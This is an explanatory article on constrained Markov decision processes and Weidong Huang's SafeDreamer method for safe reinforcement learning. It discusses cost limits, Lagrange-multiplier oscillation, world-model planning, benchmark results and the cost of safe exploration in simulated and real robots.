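# Weidong Huang's constrained-MDP approach to safe agent behavior

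## Safety as a limit on expected cost

Weidong Huang is a research engineer at the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). He works on robotics and on reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error. He took a bachelor's degree at South China Normal University in 2021 and a master's at Beihang University in 2024. While visiting Peking University, he led the work on *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023), a method for training agents under safety limits, which he and his colleagues presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in Vienna in May 2024. With the same Peking University group he co-wrote *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a set of simulated test tasks, and *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), a software library. At BIGAI he has moved to walking robots, and *ECO* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues,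 2026) limits the energy a small humanoid uses. The computer-science bibliography dblp lists him as *Weidong Huang 0008*, one of eight entries for that name. Another of the eight is also at Beihang, so it is worth checking affiliations and co-authors before crediting a paper to him.

These papers define safe behavior for an agent in the same way. An agent is a program that observes its situation, acts, and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks an action in each situation. The total reward varies between runs of the same policy because both the world and the policy's choices involve chance. Training therefore adjusts the policy with the aim of maximizing the expected return, which is the average total reward over all possible runs.

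In one Safety-Gymnasium task, a small robot moves on a flat floor with a goal, eight circular hazard zones and one vase, in a layout that changes at random from run to run. It has one control for driving forward or back and another for turning. Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* documentation gives the reward at each step as (D_last − D_now)β, where D_last and D_now are the distances to the goal before and after the step and β is a scaling factor. Driving back and forth gains nothing, because each retreat cancels an advance. The robot also gets a bonus for reaching the goal, which then moves somewhere else. The run, or episode, ends after 1,000 steps. The hazards are only marked areas, so the robot can drive through them. If one lies on the straight line to the goal, the reward favors doing so.

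Subtracting a fixed fine from the reward for every step in a hazard is an unreliable way to make an agent safe. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced the test suite that Safety-Gymnasium extends, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If trips pay well enough, reckless driving is worth the fines. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper behind that suite, Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue that designers also cannot work out beforehand which fine will produce which level of safety. Too small a fine leaves the agent unsafe, and too large a fine may stop it from learning anything. They propose choosing an acceptable collision rate instead and letting the training procedure adjust the fine (mathematically, a Lagrange multiplier) until the car meets that rate.

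### The constrained Markov decision process

The formal statement of this idea is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Huang and his co-authors credit it to Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. It has these parts:

- a set of states S. In the example a state covers where the robot is, how it is moving, and where the goal, hazards and vase are;
- a set of actions A, here the settings of the two controls;
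- transition probabilities P(s′|s, a), the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the present state and action, whatever came before;
- a reward function R;
- a cost function C, a second number that the task reports separately from the reward, with a cost limit b;
- a distribution μ over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards and costs count for less.

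For a policy π, the expected return and the expected cost are

J_R(π) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

J_C(π) = E[C₀ + γC₁ + γ²C₂ + …]

where E is the average over everything random and the small numbers count the steps. The problem is to find the policy with the largest J_R(π) among all those for which J_C(π) ≤ b. A CMDP can have several costs, each with its own limit, but Huang and colleagues work with one in *SafeDreamer*.

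More reward is always better, but lowering the expected cost helps only until it reaches the limit b. Under a limit of 25, a policy with an expected cost of 24 is as acceptable as one with a cost of zero, and is better if it earns more reward. Ray and colleagues defend this by arguing that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, past which further reductions in cost make the system no safer in any useful sense. That is plausible when cost measures wear on a motor. It is harder to accept when each unit of cost represents an injury, and a designer would then want b at or close to zero.

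### Who sets the charges and the limit

In Ray and colleagues' design, the simulator reports the costs, but the system's human designer decides what it reports and picks the threshold. In the code in Safety-Gymnasium's *Task Example*, the vase in level 1 of the goal task is set to "is_constrained=False", so knocking it over adds nothing to the cost. Level 2 has ten vases with the setting at True, so the same collision does add to the cost. A level-1 robot can therefore knock over the vase in every episode and still have a perfect safety record. How well anyone can specify such costs for real settings is a separate problem.

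Designers also choose the size of each cost. In the older OpenAI suite, a step costs 1 if anything unsafe happened and 0 otherwise, so an episode's total is the number of unsafe steps. Ji and colleagues object that this discards information, since a robot that nudges a vase incurs the same cost as one that sends it flying. Safety-Gymnasium's *Geom* documentation accordingly gives a graded rule for hazards. Inside the zone, the cost is proportional to the zone's radius minus the robot's distance from its center, so it rises from zero at the edge to its maximum at the center.

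The other tasks apply the same scheme to different behavior. Robots push boxes, press a series of buttons, run in circles or run as fast as they can. Depending on the task, they incur costs for touching pillars, bumping into moving objects called gremlins, pressing the wrong button, crossing a boundary or exceeding a speed limit. In one pair of tasks, two robotic hands pass a ball between them, and the cost is 1 whenever a joint of the forefinger bends more than 10 degrees in either direction. Costs can also represent things other than harm. *ECO* uses one constraint for energy and another for the symmetry of the gait. Huang and colleagues tuned the energy limit through a step-by-step search rather than taking it from an outside requirement.

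### Three ways to add up the cost

The formula for J_C discounts future costs, but researchers mostly report undiscounted costs. Suppose the robot spends 25 of its 1,000 steps in hazards, spread evenly through the episode, and each of those 25 steps has a cost of 1.

- Its undiscounted episode cost is 25. This is the quantity that Ray and colleagues constrain, and they set the limit at 25.
- Its average cost per step is 0.025.
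- Its discounted cost, with the discount factor of 0.99 that Ji and colleagues use in training, is about 2.5.

The same behavior gives three different figures, so a limit means little unless we know which sum it applies to. If 25 were a limit on the discounted sum, this robot could spend about 250 of every 1,000 steps in hazards. With a discount factor of 0.99, an unsafe act at step 500 also counts less than one hundredth as much as the same act at the start, which makes more sense for money than for collisions. Ji and colleagues define the CMDP with the discounted sum, but judge the trained policies by cost per episode against a limit of 25.

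*ECO*, a later paper by Huang and colleagues, recommends discounted totals for long-term requirements, such as energy use over a period, and per-step averages for a style of movement. Ray and colleagues also use a "cost rate", which divides the total cost from training by the number of training steps. It is easy to confuse with the per-step average of a finished policy, but it includes the harm an agent does while it is still learning.

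### What an expected-cost limit permits

The limit applies to the average cost across episodes. Suppose episode cost is undiscounted, the limit b is 2, and the goal robot can follow one of two policies. Policy A crosses the corner of a hazard for two steps in every episode. Policy B avoids hazards in 99 episodes out of 100 but gets stuck in one for 200 steps in the other episode. Both have an expected cost of 2, so both comply. If B earns slightly more reward because it spends less time on detours, B is the better solution to the CMDP.

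Whether that is tolerable depends on what the cost measures. If the robot is only scuffing the floor, two hundred steps in a row do no more damage than two hundred spread out. But if a long stay in the hazard destroys the robot or hurts someone, the average cost doesn't reflect that harm.

Ray and colleagues list stricter limits that other researchers have built on the same framework. A chance constraint caps the probability that the total cost reaches some level. A limit on conditional value at risk caps the average cost over the worst fraction of outcomes, such as the worst 1%. A per-state limit requires the expected cost of the next action to stay below a threshold in every state, so a policy cannot offset a high expected cost in one state with low ones in others. *SafeDreamer* also cites work toward constraints that hold "almost surely", meaning with probability one.

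| Limit | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected episode cost at most 2 | complies (2) | complies (2) |
| Chance of an episode costing 10 or more at most 0.5% | complies (0%) | fails (1%) |
| Average over the worst 1% of episodes at most 2 | complies (2) | fails (200) |
| Episode cost at most 2, almost surely | complies | fails |
| No expected cost in any state | fails | fails |

The stricter limits also have weaknesses. A chance constraint ignores how severe failures are, so a policy whose rare failure has a cost of 900 scores the same as B. It is also sensitive to the cost threshold the designer chooses. If the chance of a cost of 2 or more is capped at 5%, A now fails in every episode while B passes. The worst-tail measure counts severity, but its value depends on the fraction of episodes it covers. B averages 40 over the worst 5% of episodes and 2 over all of them. The per-state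 limit at zero rejects A, even though A would be a good robot in many applications.

An expected-cost limit still restricts rare disasters to some extent. When costs are never negative, the chance of an episode costing K or more is at most b/K, by Markov's inequality. With b = 2, at most one episode in a hundred can cost 200, which is how often B has one. With b = 0.02, at most one in ten thousand can. At b = 0, the expected-cost limit is equivalent to a strict limit of zero on every episode, because an average of non-negative numbers is zero only if all of them are zero (leaving aside events of probability zero). This is a good reason to care about the near-zero costs that *SafeDreamer* aims for. A low limit on the average provides much of the protection of a strict one, provided the cost function assigns costs to the right things.

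The limit also applies to the true average cost, which a test can only estimate from a sample. Ten test episodes of policy B would incur no cost about 90% of the time, and thirty would incur none about 74% of the time. Ji and colleagues base their scores on ten evaluation runs with several random seeds, which is enough to compare training methods on ordinary performance but far too little to rule out a policy like B.

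### Standing still

A safety score means little without the task score. A robot that starts clear of the hazards and never moves has a cost of zero, so it satisfies every limit b in the table.

In practice, an agent can stay within the cost limit while making almost no progress on its task. Ji and colleagues tested Doggo, a simulated four-legged robot, on level 2 of the goal task. PPO, a standard training method with no safety constraint, earned a reward of 42.04 at an average cost of 123.30. They also ran eight constrained methods with a cost limit of 25. All eight stayed within the limit, seven of them with a cost of exactly zero, but none earned a reward above 0.28.

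The simpler goal task with the two-control robot is a fairer test of what constraints can do. In this task, unconstrained PPO earned a reward of 26.32 at a cost of 48.20, while the best method that stayed within the cost limit earned 18.99 at a cost of 22.87. That method kept about 72% of PPO's reward at less than half the cost, though its cost was still close to the limit.

Ray and colleagues had earlier run into the same problem with Doggo. Ordinary training taught the robot to walk, so its body was not the obstacle, but PPO with an adjustable penalty averaged a return of zero across the six constrained Doggo tasks. Their rule for comparing agents ranks every agent that keeps the limit above every agent that breaks it. A motionless robot therefore ranks above one that reaches many goals but breaks the limit with a cost of 26. Agents that keep the limit are compared by return, so a motionless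 robot ranks below a compliant one that reaches goals.

The difficulty grows as the limit tightens. Huang and colleagues motivate *SafeDreamer* by observing that when the limit is near zero, existing methods with an adjustable penalty often either break the limit or keep it but fail to complete the task.

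## How SafeDreamer combines Lagrange multipliers with planning

The adjustable penalty in those methods, the Lagrange multiplier λ, works as a price on cost. For a policy π and a cost limit b, the method computes a score:

J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − b), with λ ≥ 0

Suppose that for each policy we choose the λ that makes this score as low as possible. If the policy breaks the limit, J_C − b is positive, and raising λ pushes the score down without end. If the policy keeps the limit, J_C − b is zero or negative, so the lowest score comes at λ = 0 and equals the reward J_R. Picking the policy with the best of these worst-case scores therefore rules out every policy that breaks the limit and ranks the others by reward, which is the original constrained problem. In symbols:

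max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − b)

Huang and colleagues state SafeDreamer's objective in this form, with J_R and J_C estimated inside a learned simulator.

No program can try every λ for every policy, so training alternates between the two. It improves the policy at the current price, measures the cost, and then adjusts the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + β(J_C − b))

Here β is a small step size. The price rises while cost is over the limit and falls while there is slack.

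### Why the price oscillates

Suppose a robot has only two policies and a cost limit b of 2. The fast policy earns a reward of 30 at a cost of 50, and the slow one earns 20 at a cost of 0. At a fixed λ, the fast policy scores 30 − 48λ and the slow one 20 + 2λ, so they tie at λ = 0.2. No fixed λ gives a cost near 2, because at any lower λ the fast policy scores higher, with 25 times the permitted cost, and at any higher λ the slow policy does, leaving the allowance unused.

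Suppose λ starts at zero and β = 0.001. Each round with the fast policy raises λ by 0.048, so after five rounds λ reaches 0.240 and the robot switches to the slow policy. Each slow round lowers λ by only 0.002. Once λ drops below 0.2, a single fast round pushes it up again, and another 24 slow rounds bring it back down. The robot therefore uses the fast policy in one round out of 25, so its cost averages 2 and its reward 20.4. That is the best average within the limit, but no single round has a cost of 2. If training stops on a fast round, the finished robot has a cost of 50.

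Real policies change gradually, which adds a delay. While a policy is still learning to avoid hazards, its cost stays over the limit and λ keeps climbing past the value it needs. The policy then becomes too cautious, and λ takes a long time to come down. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, saw these swings, or overshoots that settled slowly, in most of the Safety Gym tasks they tried. Making λ move faster shrank the swings but also lowered the reward, because λ then jumped between extremes.

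The right value of λ also depends on the scale of the rewards. If a designer multiplies every reward in the example by ten, the switching point moves from 0.2 to 2. *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the manual for the Peking University group's OmniSafe library, warns that results are sensitive to the starting value and step size of λ.

Stooke and colleagues' remedy comes from industrial control, where a PID controller combines a proportional, an integral and a derivative term. Their rule is

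λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·D)

Δ is the current violation, J_C − b. I is the running sum of violations, which can't fall below zero. D is the rise in cost since the last round, or zero if cost fell. The three K values are settings. The ordinary update corresponds to the I term alone. The Δ term responds at once to a violation and disappears when the violation ends. The D term raises the multiplier while cost is climbing, including before cost reaches the limit.

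The augmented Lagrangian instead changes the penalty itself, from λΔ to λΔ + (μ/2)Δ². The penalty then rises at a rate of λ + μΔ per unit of extra cost, which is high whenever the policy is far over the limit, even if λ is still small. After each step, λ becomes λ + μΔ, or zero if that is negative, and the weight μ never decreases.

The evidence that these versions help is mixed. In Stooke and colleagues' experiments, adding the proportional term damped the swings while keeping reward high. But in tests for *Saute RL* (2022), PID and ordinary multipliers performed about equally well, even after much tuning. On a task with a simulated car, the PID version had an average cost of 13.72, but one episode in ten had a cost of 48 or more.

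Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, did 2,480 training runs on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks and found no update rule that was consistently best. They tried only one PID setting, with the derivative term switched off. On the simpler goal task, PPO with an ordinary multiplier earned a reward of 22.83 under a cost limit of 25, with an average cost of 25.52. Under a limit of 10, it kept to the limit but earned only 6.62. The PID version earned 22.34 under the same limit, but its cost was 27.47.

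Oscillation is still an open problem in 2026. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes another controller to reduce it, and treats the ordinary and PID rules as special cases of that controller.

### An apparent misprint in the PID rule

One version of SafeDreamer uses the PID rule, which Huang and colleagues print in their appendix, citing Stooke and colleagues. The printed rule differs from the original in one line, where it adds the rise in cost, D, rather than the violation, Δ, to the running sum I.

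That would change the behavior a good deal. If cost is stuck at 10 under a limit of 2, the original sum grows by 8 every round until λ is large enough to matter, while the printed sum doesn't grow at all. If cost moves back and forth between 0 and 2, always within the limit, the original sum stays at zero, but the printed sum grows by 2 at every rise and never falls, because D is never negative. Only the cap of 0.1 that Huang and colleagues place on λ would stop it from growing.

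This is probably a slip in the write-up. The code in OmniSafe, which the same group maintains, accumulates the violation as Stooke and colleagues do. Anyone reimplementing SafeDreamer from the paper should use Stooke and colleagues' original line. The main results don't depend on this line because they come from a version that uses the augmented Lagrangian.

### The world model and its critics

SafeDreamer extends DreamerV3, an agent that learns a world model, which simulates its surroundings, and improves its policy on imagined experience. An encoder compresses each camera image into a compact code. A recurrent network, which carries a memory of earlier steps, predicts the next code from the current one and the chosen action. Decoders use the memory and code to predict the image and reward. Huang and colleagues add a decoder that predicts the cost.

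All these parts train together on stored experience, in batches of 64 sequences of 16 steps each. Training penalizes errors in the predicted image, reward and cost, and differences between the code the network predicted and the code computed from the next image.

The model imagines only 15 steps ahead, so two further networks, the critics, estimate the total reward and total cost that lie beyond. For cost, the program works backward from the last imagined step H, where it uses the critic's estimate V. At each earlier step t it computes

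G_t = C_t + γ[(1 − w)V_(t+1) + w·G_(t+1)]

C_t is the predicted cost, γ is the discount factor of 0.997, and w is a mixing weight of 0.95. A higher w gives more weight to the imagined costs and less to the critic. Costs are hard for a critic to learn because most steps have none. SafeDreamer's critics therefore predict probabilities over a fixed set of values on a roughly logarithmic scale, a technique taken from DreamerV3.

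### Searching for a safe plan

The first version of SafeDreamer, called OSRP for "online safety-reward planning", searches for a plan every time the robot has to act. It uses the constrained cross-entropy method, which Min Wen and Ufuk Topcu published in 2018:

1. Draw 500 action sequences, each 15 steps long, from a bell-shaped distribution. In tasks without images, add 25 from a policy trained only for reward.
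2. Run each sequence through the world model and add up its predicted reward and cost.
3. Admit the sequences whose predicted cost is low enough.
4. If too few pass, rank all the sequences by lowest cost. Otherwise rank the admitted ones by reward.
5. Recenter the distribution on the best sequences and narrow or widen it to match their spread.
6. After six rounds, draw one sequence, carry out its first action and start again.

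The admission test scales the planned cost up to a whole episode:

(planned cost / H) × L < b

H is the planning horizon of 15 steps, L is the episode length of 1,000, and b is 2. Ignoring discounting and SafeDreamer's repetition of each action for four steps, the planned cost must stay below 2 × 15 / 1,000 = 0.03. A plan with one step that costs 1 would fail, because its cost scaled to a full episode is about 67, which is above the limit of 2.

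This test is much stricter than the CMDP, which would let the robot be in a hazard for two such steps at some point in the episode. Avoiding hazards earlier in the episode does not relax the test, so every 15-step plan has to look safe enough to repeat for the whole episode. But the test doesn't cover anything after step 15, so a plan can pass even if it puts the robot on course for a collision at step 20.

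The second version, OSRP-Lag, accounts for cost beyond the planning horizon, which it estimates with the cost critic. It keeps the same admission test but ranks the plans that pass by reward minus λ times long-term cost, so λ affects only the choice among those plans. The PID rule sets λ from the cost of real episodes.

Searching this way takes at least 3,000 imagined sequences for every decision, which may be too slow for a robot that must react quickly. BSRP-Lag, the third version, plans in the background, during training. The world model generates 15-step sequences from stored situations, and training adjusts the policy to raise reward and variety of action while an augmented Lagrangian penalizes cost. The finished policy then acts without searching. To push costs closer to zero, Huang and colleagues compare the limit with the sum of cost over the imagined steps rather than the average.

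Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, criticize the fixed threshold in this kind of search because it treats the predicted costs as exact. Their planner looks for plans with predicted costs no higher than the current safe policy's, and uses that policy if it finds none. They credit SafeDreamer with state-of-the-art results on image-based tasks, but say that methods built on Dreamer struggle with large continuous state and action spaces.

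### What the experiments found

Huang and colleagues' main experiment covers five Safety-Gymnasium tasks in which the robot has only camera images. The Point robot, which has two controls, does two levels of the goal task, pushes a box and presses buttons, and a two-wheeled car does the simpler goal task. The team trained each agent in five separate runs of 2 million steps. To compare methods at a low limit, they cut the rival methods' cost limit from the usual 25 to 2.

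BSRP-Lag earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier method that combines a world model with Lagrange multipliers, but incurred 94.3% less cost. However, LAMBDA builds on the first version of Dreamer and SafeDreamer on the third, so some of that gap may come from a better world model rather than from how SafeDreamer handles cost.

Huang and colleagues also tested BSRP-Lag in three comparisons outside the main five tasks. Two were against DreamerV3, which has the same underlying agent but no safety constraint. The third, in a driving simulator called MetaDrive, was against PPO with reward shaping, which changes the reward to discourage unsafe driving.

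| Task | SafeDreamer | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Car-Racing (cost for each step with a skidding wheel) | reward 763.1, cost 0.04 | DreamerV3: reward 775.1, cost 580.1 |
| FormulaOne (avoid barriers and track fences) | reward 25.3, cost 0.43 | DreamerV3: reward 32.2, cost 56.36 |
| MetaDrive (cost for each step colliding or off the road) | arrives in 100% of tests, cost 2.2 | PPO with reward shaping: arrives in 72%, cost 14.1 |

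Making the agent act safely lowered its reward by less than 2% in Car-Racing, where it had to avoid skids, and by about 21% in FormulaOne. In MetaDrive, the agent learned to wait for dense traffic to thin out before driving on, but the team trained and tested it on the same road and ran only ten test trips.

None of the three versions was best on every task. OSRP earned more reward than BSRP-Lag on the button task, where obstacles move, possibly because it replans at every decision. On the pushing task, only BSRP-Lag found the best strategy, wedging the robot's head into a gap in the box. Huang and colleagues suggest that the other two versions missed it because they look only 15 steps ahead and try too few plans.

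Huang and colleagues also tried a search that used the true simulator instead of a learned model, with no critics. It struggled to stay safe on the button task, which they attributed to the missing cost critic. That explanation is incomplete, since OSRP doesn't use the cost critic to choose plans either. The simulator search also used only 150 sequences, compared with OSRP's 500.

A constraint on predicted cost is only as good as the prediction. Ablations, in which the team removed or changed one part at a time, suggest that the quality of the world model matters for this reason. When they didn't train it to reconstruct images, cost did not fall at all on the simpler goal task. A larger code for each image reduced cost further on the harder goal task. Giving unsafe steps more weight in the cost predictor's training also appeared to help, probably because those steps are rare in the data.

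A later test by another team was less favorable to the basic method. *RECREG* (2026) reports results for DreamerV3 with an augmented Lagrangian, the two main components of BSRP-Lag, in the older Safety Gym suite. On the simpler goal task, this combination cut the violation rate from 5.6% to 1.1% and kept a return of 19.1 out of 22.2. Two shielding methods, which override actions they classify as unsafe, cut the rate to 0.5% or less but earned returns of about 17. *RECREG* attributes the Lagrangian method's remaining violations to a fluctuating penalty. The comparison did not include SafeDreamer itself, whose settings may do better.

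### What "nearly zero cost" means

Huang and colleagues wanted a cost of zero on the image tasks but set the limit at 2, because the cost predictor may output a tiny positive number even in a safe state. The admission test leaves little room for such errors, since an average of 0.002 per step adds up to 0.03 over 15 steps. With a limit of zero, every plan could fail the test. The planner would then rank plans by cost alone and ignore the task, which the team found kept it from converging.

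A cost limit of 2 was enough to bring the measured cost close to zero on the image tasks. BSRP-Lag, which has no admission test, could also run with a limit of zero on some tasks, but it needed more data. On tasks without images, the team calculated cost from reconstructed observations and set the limit at zero. In separate runs on the goal task, lower limits brought cost closer to zero but tended to reduce reward.

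"Nearly zero" therefore describes an average that the team measured after training, over ten test episodes per evaluation, not a bound that the method guarantees. In Car-Racing, 0.04 means one skidding step in 25 episodes, which most people would call nearly zero. The MetaDrive figure of 2.2 is harder to call that, since the car spends about two steps of each trip in a collision or off the road.

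### A successor with more information in training

In *PIGDreamer*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built on the same design. The first author is Dongchi Huang, not Weidong, though Chunhe Xia of Beihang University co-authored both papers. The team argues that an agent trained on a partial view will underestimate future risk, so they train with information that a simulator has and a deployed robot lacks, such as the exact positions of hazards. *PIGDreamer* trains a second world model on this privileged information, gives the critics access to the information, and pulls the ordinary model's codes toward codes that include it. After training, the robot runs on camera images alone.

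On three tasks from the Guard benchmark, PIGDreamer averaged a reward of 10.68 against SafeDreamer's 4.52, but took 28% more time to train. It was no safer, with an average cost of 4.59 against 4.24. Most of the gain came from one task with a four-legged robot, where PIGDreamer earned a reward of 14.18 against SafeDreamer's 2.54 at about the same cost. With a humanoid robot, both methods had costs above 10, and SafeDreamer earned almost no reward.

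PIGDreamer also failed to beat SafeDreamer on the Safety-Gymnasium button task. Dongchi Huang and colleagues report that their method's cost on that task was 12.5 in one comparison and 2.01 in another, so small differences in cost between the two methods deserve little weight. The Guard results still show that SafeDreamer's low costs on wheeled and simple robots don't automatically carry over to a robot that is harder to control.

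## How the Peking University group connects constraints to safe exploration and alignment

SafeDreamer's low costs come from tests of fully trained policies. A robot can pass such tests even if it drove through thousands of hazards while learning, or if it still misbehaves in ways the cost function leaves out. The claims that a finished policy is safe, that the learning was safe, and that the system is aligned are therefore separate. An aligned system pursues what people intend even where no explicit rule covers the case. Huang and colleagues claim both safe learning and a safe finished policy, and their Peking University co-authors have applied the same mathematics to alignment research.

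### Measuring harm during training

Safe exploration means keeping harm low while an agent is learning. An agent that learns by trial and error will sometimes try something dangerous, which hardly matters in a simulator. In 2019, Ray and colleagues expected that simulators would fall short for problems such as human-AI interaction, and that developers would start training agents directly in the real world. They proposed making constrained reinforcement learning the standard formalism for safe exploration. They argued that a fixed penalty can at best produce a safe policy by the end of training, and doesn't address the requirement to stay safe during training.

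Writing down a CMDP doesn't meet that requirement either, because the definition separates acceptable policies from unacceptable ones but doesn't include a method for reaching an acceptable policy without using unacceptable ones first. Ray and colleagues acknowledge this gap and recommend measuring it with the cost rate, ρ, which is the average cost per step over all of training. If an episode lasts T steps and the limit is d per episode, training episodes stayed within the limit on average whenever ρT ≤ d. With 1,000 steps and a limit of 25, the cost rate must be at most 0.025. Ray and colleagues count all costs, including those within the limit, because equal costs usually carry equal risk. They admit that high costs early in training can be averaged out over a long run, and that a run with widely varying costs can have the same rate as a steady one.

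Ray and colleagues also saw a limit to standard methods, because an agent with no world model and no stored experience must keep having accidents to learn about them. They therefore considered methods with a memory or a world model promising, and SafeDreamer has both.

### How safe SafeDreamer's exploration is

Huang and colleagues write that their algorithms behave safely from the beginning of training, "ensuring extensive safe exploration". Their own procedure makes that hard to accept literally. A random policy, which does nothing to avoid hazards, collects the first data. The cost predictor then learns from costs the robot has incurred, so it would have no examples to learn from if the robot had never entered a hazard. They also compare agents partly by how quickly each moves from an initially unsafe policy to one that keeps within the limit. SafeDreamer came close to zero cost within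 200,000 steps in Car-Racing but needed 1.5 million in FormulaOne.

Latyshev and colleagues compared the cost rate of SafeDreamer with those of their own method, SPOWL, and TD-MPC2, a world-model agent without a safety constraint. The table gives the finished policy's cost per episode and the average cost per 1,000 training steps, after 5 million steps.

| Task | SafeDreamer, finished | SafeDreamer, in training | SPOWL, finished | SPOWL, in training | TD-MPC2, in training |
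|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, simpler goal task | 0 | 12.7 | 1.0 | 11.3 | 56.3 |
| Point, harder goal task | 0 | 22.1 | 4.8 | 28.0 | 164.1 |
| Point, button task | 0.3 | 15.9 | 5.4 | 26.9 | 121.9 |
| Doggo, simpler goal task | 0 | 26.0 | 0.3 | 28.6 | 65.9 |

On the car task, SafeDreamer's finished policy incurred no cost, but the car accumulated a total cost of about 63,500 while learning, 77% less than with TD-MPC2. That total would satisfy Ray and colleagues' inequality for a limit of 25, but not for the limit of 2 that Huang and colleagues set on image tasks. With the four-legged Doggo, SafeDreamer ended with a cost of 26 per 1,000 steps and a reward of only 1.1, so the robot learned almost nothing useful.

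The comparison may not show SafeDreamer at its best. Latyshev and colleagues gave every method sensor readings instead of camera images, and SafeDreamer's car earned a reward of 6.6, compared with 31.3 for SPOWL's. Still, the figures support the claim that SafeDreamer explores more safely than an unconstrained agent, which is a weaker claim than the one Huang and colleagues made.

Some harm in training is hard to avoid. Latyshev and colleagues explain that an agent has to visit potentially unsafe states to learn an accurate world model, and that it could avoid them all only if it already knew where they were. The limit on a plan's cost must be loose enough to let the agent explore and tight enough to make the final policy safe.

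They tried fixed limits from 1 to 25, including a critic's long-term estimate in each plan's predicted cost. At the lowest limits the agent barely learned. Its early policy was unsafe, so the critic predicted high costs, and performance improved only once those predictions fell below the limit. At higher limits, violations rose steeply. They also tried leaving out the critic and counting only the next three steps. The agent then learned faster because its early predictions were too optimistic, but a limit of 1 could allow about 70 violations in a 200-step episode. Far smaller limits kept the agent safe but greatly reduced its reward.

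SPOWL's limit follows the predicted cost of its current safe policy, so it tightens as that policy improves. But the limit is likely to be loosest early on, when the policy is at its worst. Latyshev and colleagues acknowledge that violations may occur in this phase and say they are working on reducing them.

### Learning from stored data first

A robot could avoid some of this harm by learning about hazards from recordings. *FOSP* (Cao, Xin and colleagues, 2025) extends SafeDreamer to do this. It trains a world model and a policy on stored data before the robot acts, then freezes that policy and trains a second one as the robot gathers new experience. At each step both policies propose an action, and the program picks one at random, with better odds for the action with the higher estimated reward minus estimated cost.

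Someone still has to collect the stored data, and in the simulated tasks, 200 of the 600 recorded runs came from an unsafe policy and another 200 from a random one. Leaving out the unsafe runs would not have helped. When Cao and colleagues raised the share of safe data, the policy became aggressive and often broke the constraint, while a larger share of unsafe data made it too cautious. They attribute both failures to the world model's inability to predict costs accurately from unbalanced data. For the same reason, a robot trained only on examples of careful driving may not learn what to avoid.

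Training on stored data also didn't make the first real steps safe on every task. On the pushing task, the policy had a cost of 18.1 before it gathered any new experience and 0.1 after 500,000 more steps. Across five tasks, FOSP finished with an average reward of 16.6 and a cost of 0.54, compared with 12.5 and 1.01 for SafeDreamer, which was trained in the same two stages.

Cao and colleagues then tested a real robot arm that had to reach a target without hitting obstacles, including some that were absent from the stored data. They ran 20 tests on each of three tasks. The arm hit an obstacle in 50–60% of tests before fine-tuning, 40–45% during it and 20–30% afterward. Its success rate rose from 20–40% to 50–65%. That is a large improvement from a few trials, but the arm still hit obstacles too often for people to stand near it safely.

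### Keeping random exploration inside a model

Huang's later work at BIGAI addresses a different source of danger. Training usually adds randomness on purpose, so that the agent discovers actions it would not otherwise try. For a humanoid balancing on one foot, a small random movement can mean a fall. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Large-Scale Pretraining and Efficient Finetuning*, confine the random exploration to a world model while the robot adapts to a new setting. Their framework, called LIFT, has three stages:

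1. Train a walking policy in about a thousand or more simulations running in parallel. The policy outputs an average action and a spread around it, and at this stage the simulated robots try random actions within that spread.
2. Train a world model on the stored data from these simulations.
3. Put the robot in the new setting, where it always takes the average action. After each batch of data, update the world model, let the policy explore at random inside it for up to 20 steps at a time, and use the imagined experience to improve the policy.

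The world model has to stay accurate when random actions take it into unfamiliar situations. SafeDreamer's model learns everything from data, but LIFT's starts from the equations of motion:

M·a + C + G = B·τ + F

Here a is the acceleration of the robot's body and joints, τ is the motor torque, and F is the contact forces and losses such as friction. M, C, G and B describe mass, the effects of existing motion, gravity, and how the motors act on the joints. The program can calculate these from the robot's known shape and mass, so a neural network only has to learn F and how uncertain each prediction is. When Huang and colleagues used a purely neural model trained on the same data instead, it predicted physically implausible body heights and the policy failed to learn.

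They first tested LIFT by moving a simulated Booster T1 humanoid from one physics simulator to another and having it walk at new speeds. The robot learned to track target speeds of up to 1.5 meters per second, although its earlier training had stopped at 1 meter per second. This took at most 40,000 steps, or about 800 seconds of robot time. Standard methods that fine-tuned without a world model became unstable or collapsed.

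On the real Booster T1, the team deliberately started from a policy that worked in both simulators but failed on the hardware. After training on 80 to 590 seconds of real data, the robot stood more upright, walked more smoothly and held its speed better. The process took several hours because data collection and training alternated, and it relied on a motion-capture system to measure the robot's height.

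LIFT treats the problem as an ordinary Markov decision process, with a reward but no cost function or cost limit. Separate rules stop an episode when quantities such as body tilt or speed go out of bounds, and human operators stop the robot remotely if it drifts toward an obstacle. LIFT says that collecting real data this way "still carries inherent risks". Removing random actions prevents some falls, but a deterministic policy can still walk the robot into a wall. The team evaluated LIFT by reward and speed tracking, so it has no cost rate to compare with SafeDreamer's.

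### Learning costs from human judgments

In all the work so far, programmers wrote the costs or people marked violations by hand. Ray and colleagues suggested that methods for learning a reward function from human data could also learn a cost function. They expected learned costs to carry over between tasks better than learned rewards. A rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building, whereas a reward for assembling one product may be useless for the next.

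Members of the Peking University group applied constraints to language model training. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) extends reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to produce answers that people prefer. Huang is not an author, but Jiaming Ji and Yaodong Yang worked on both *Safe RLHF* and *SafeDreamer*.

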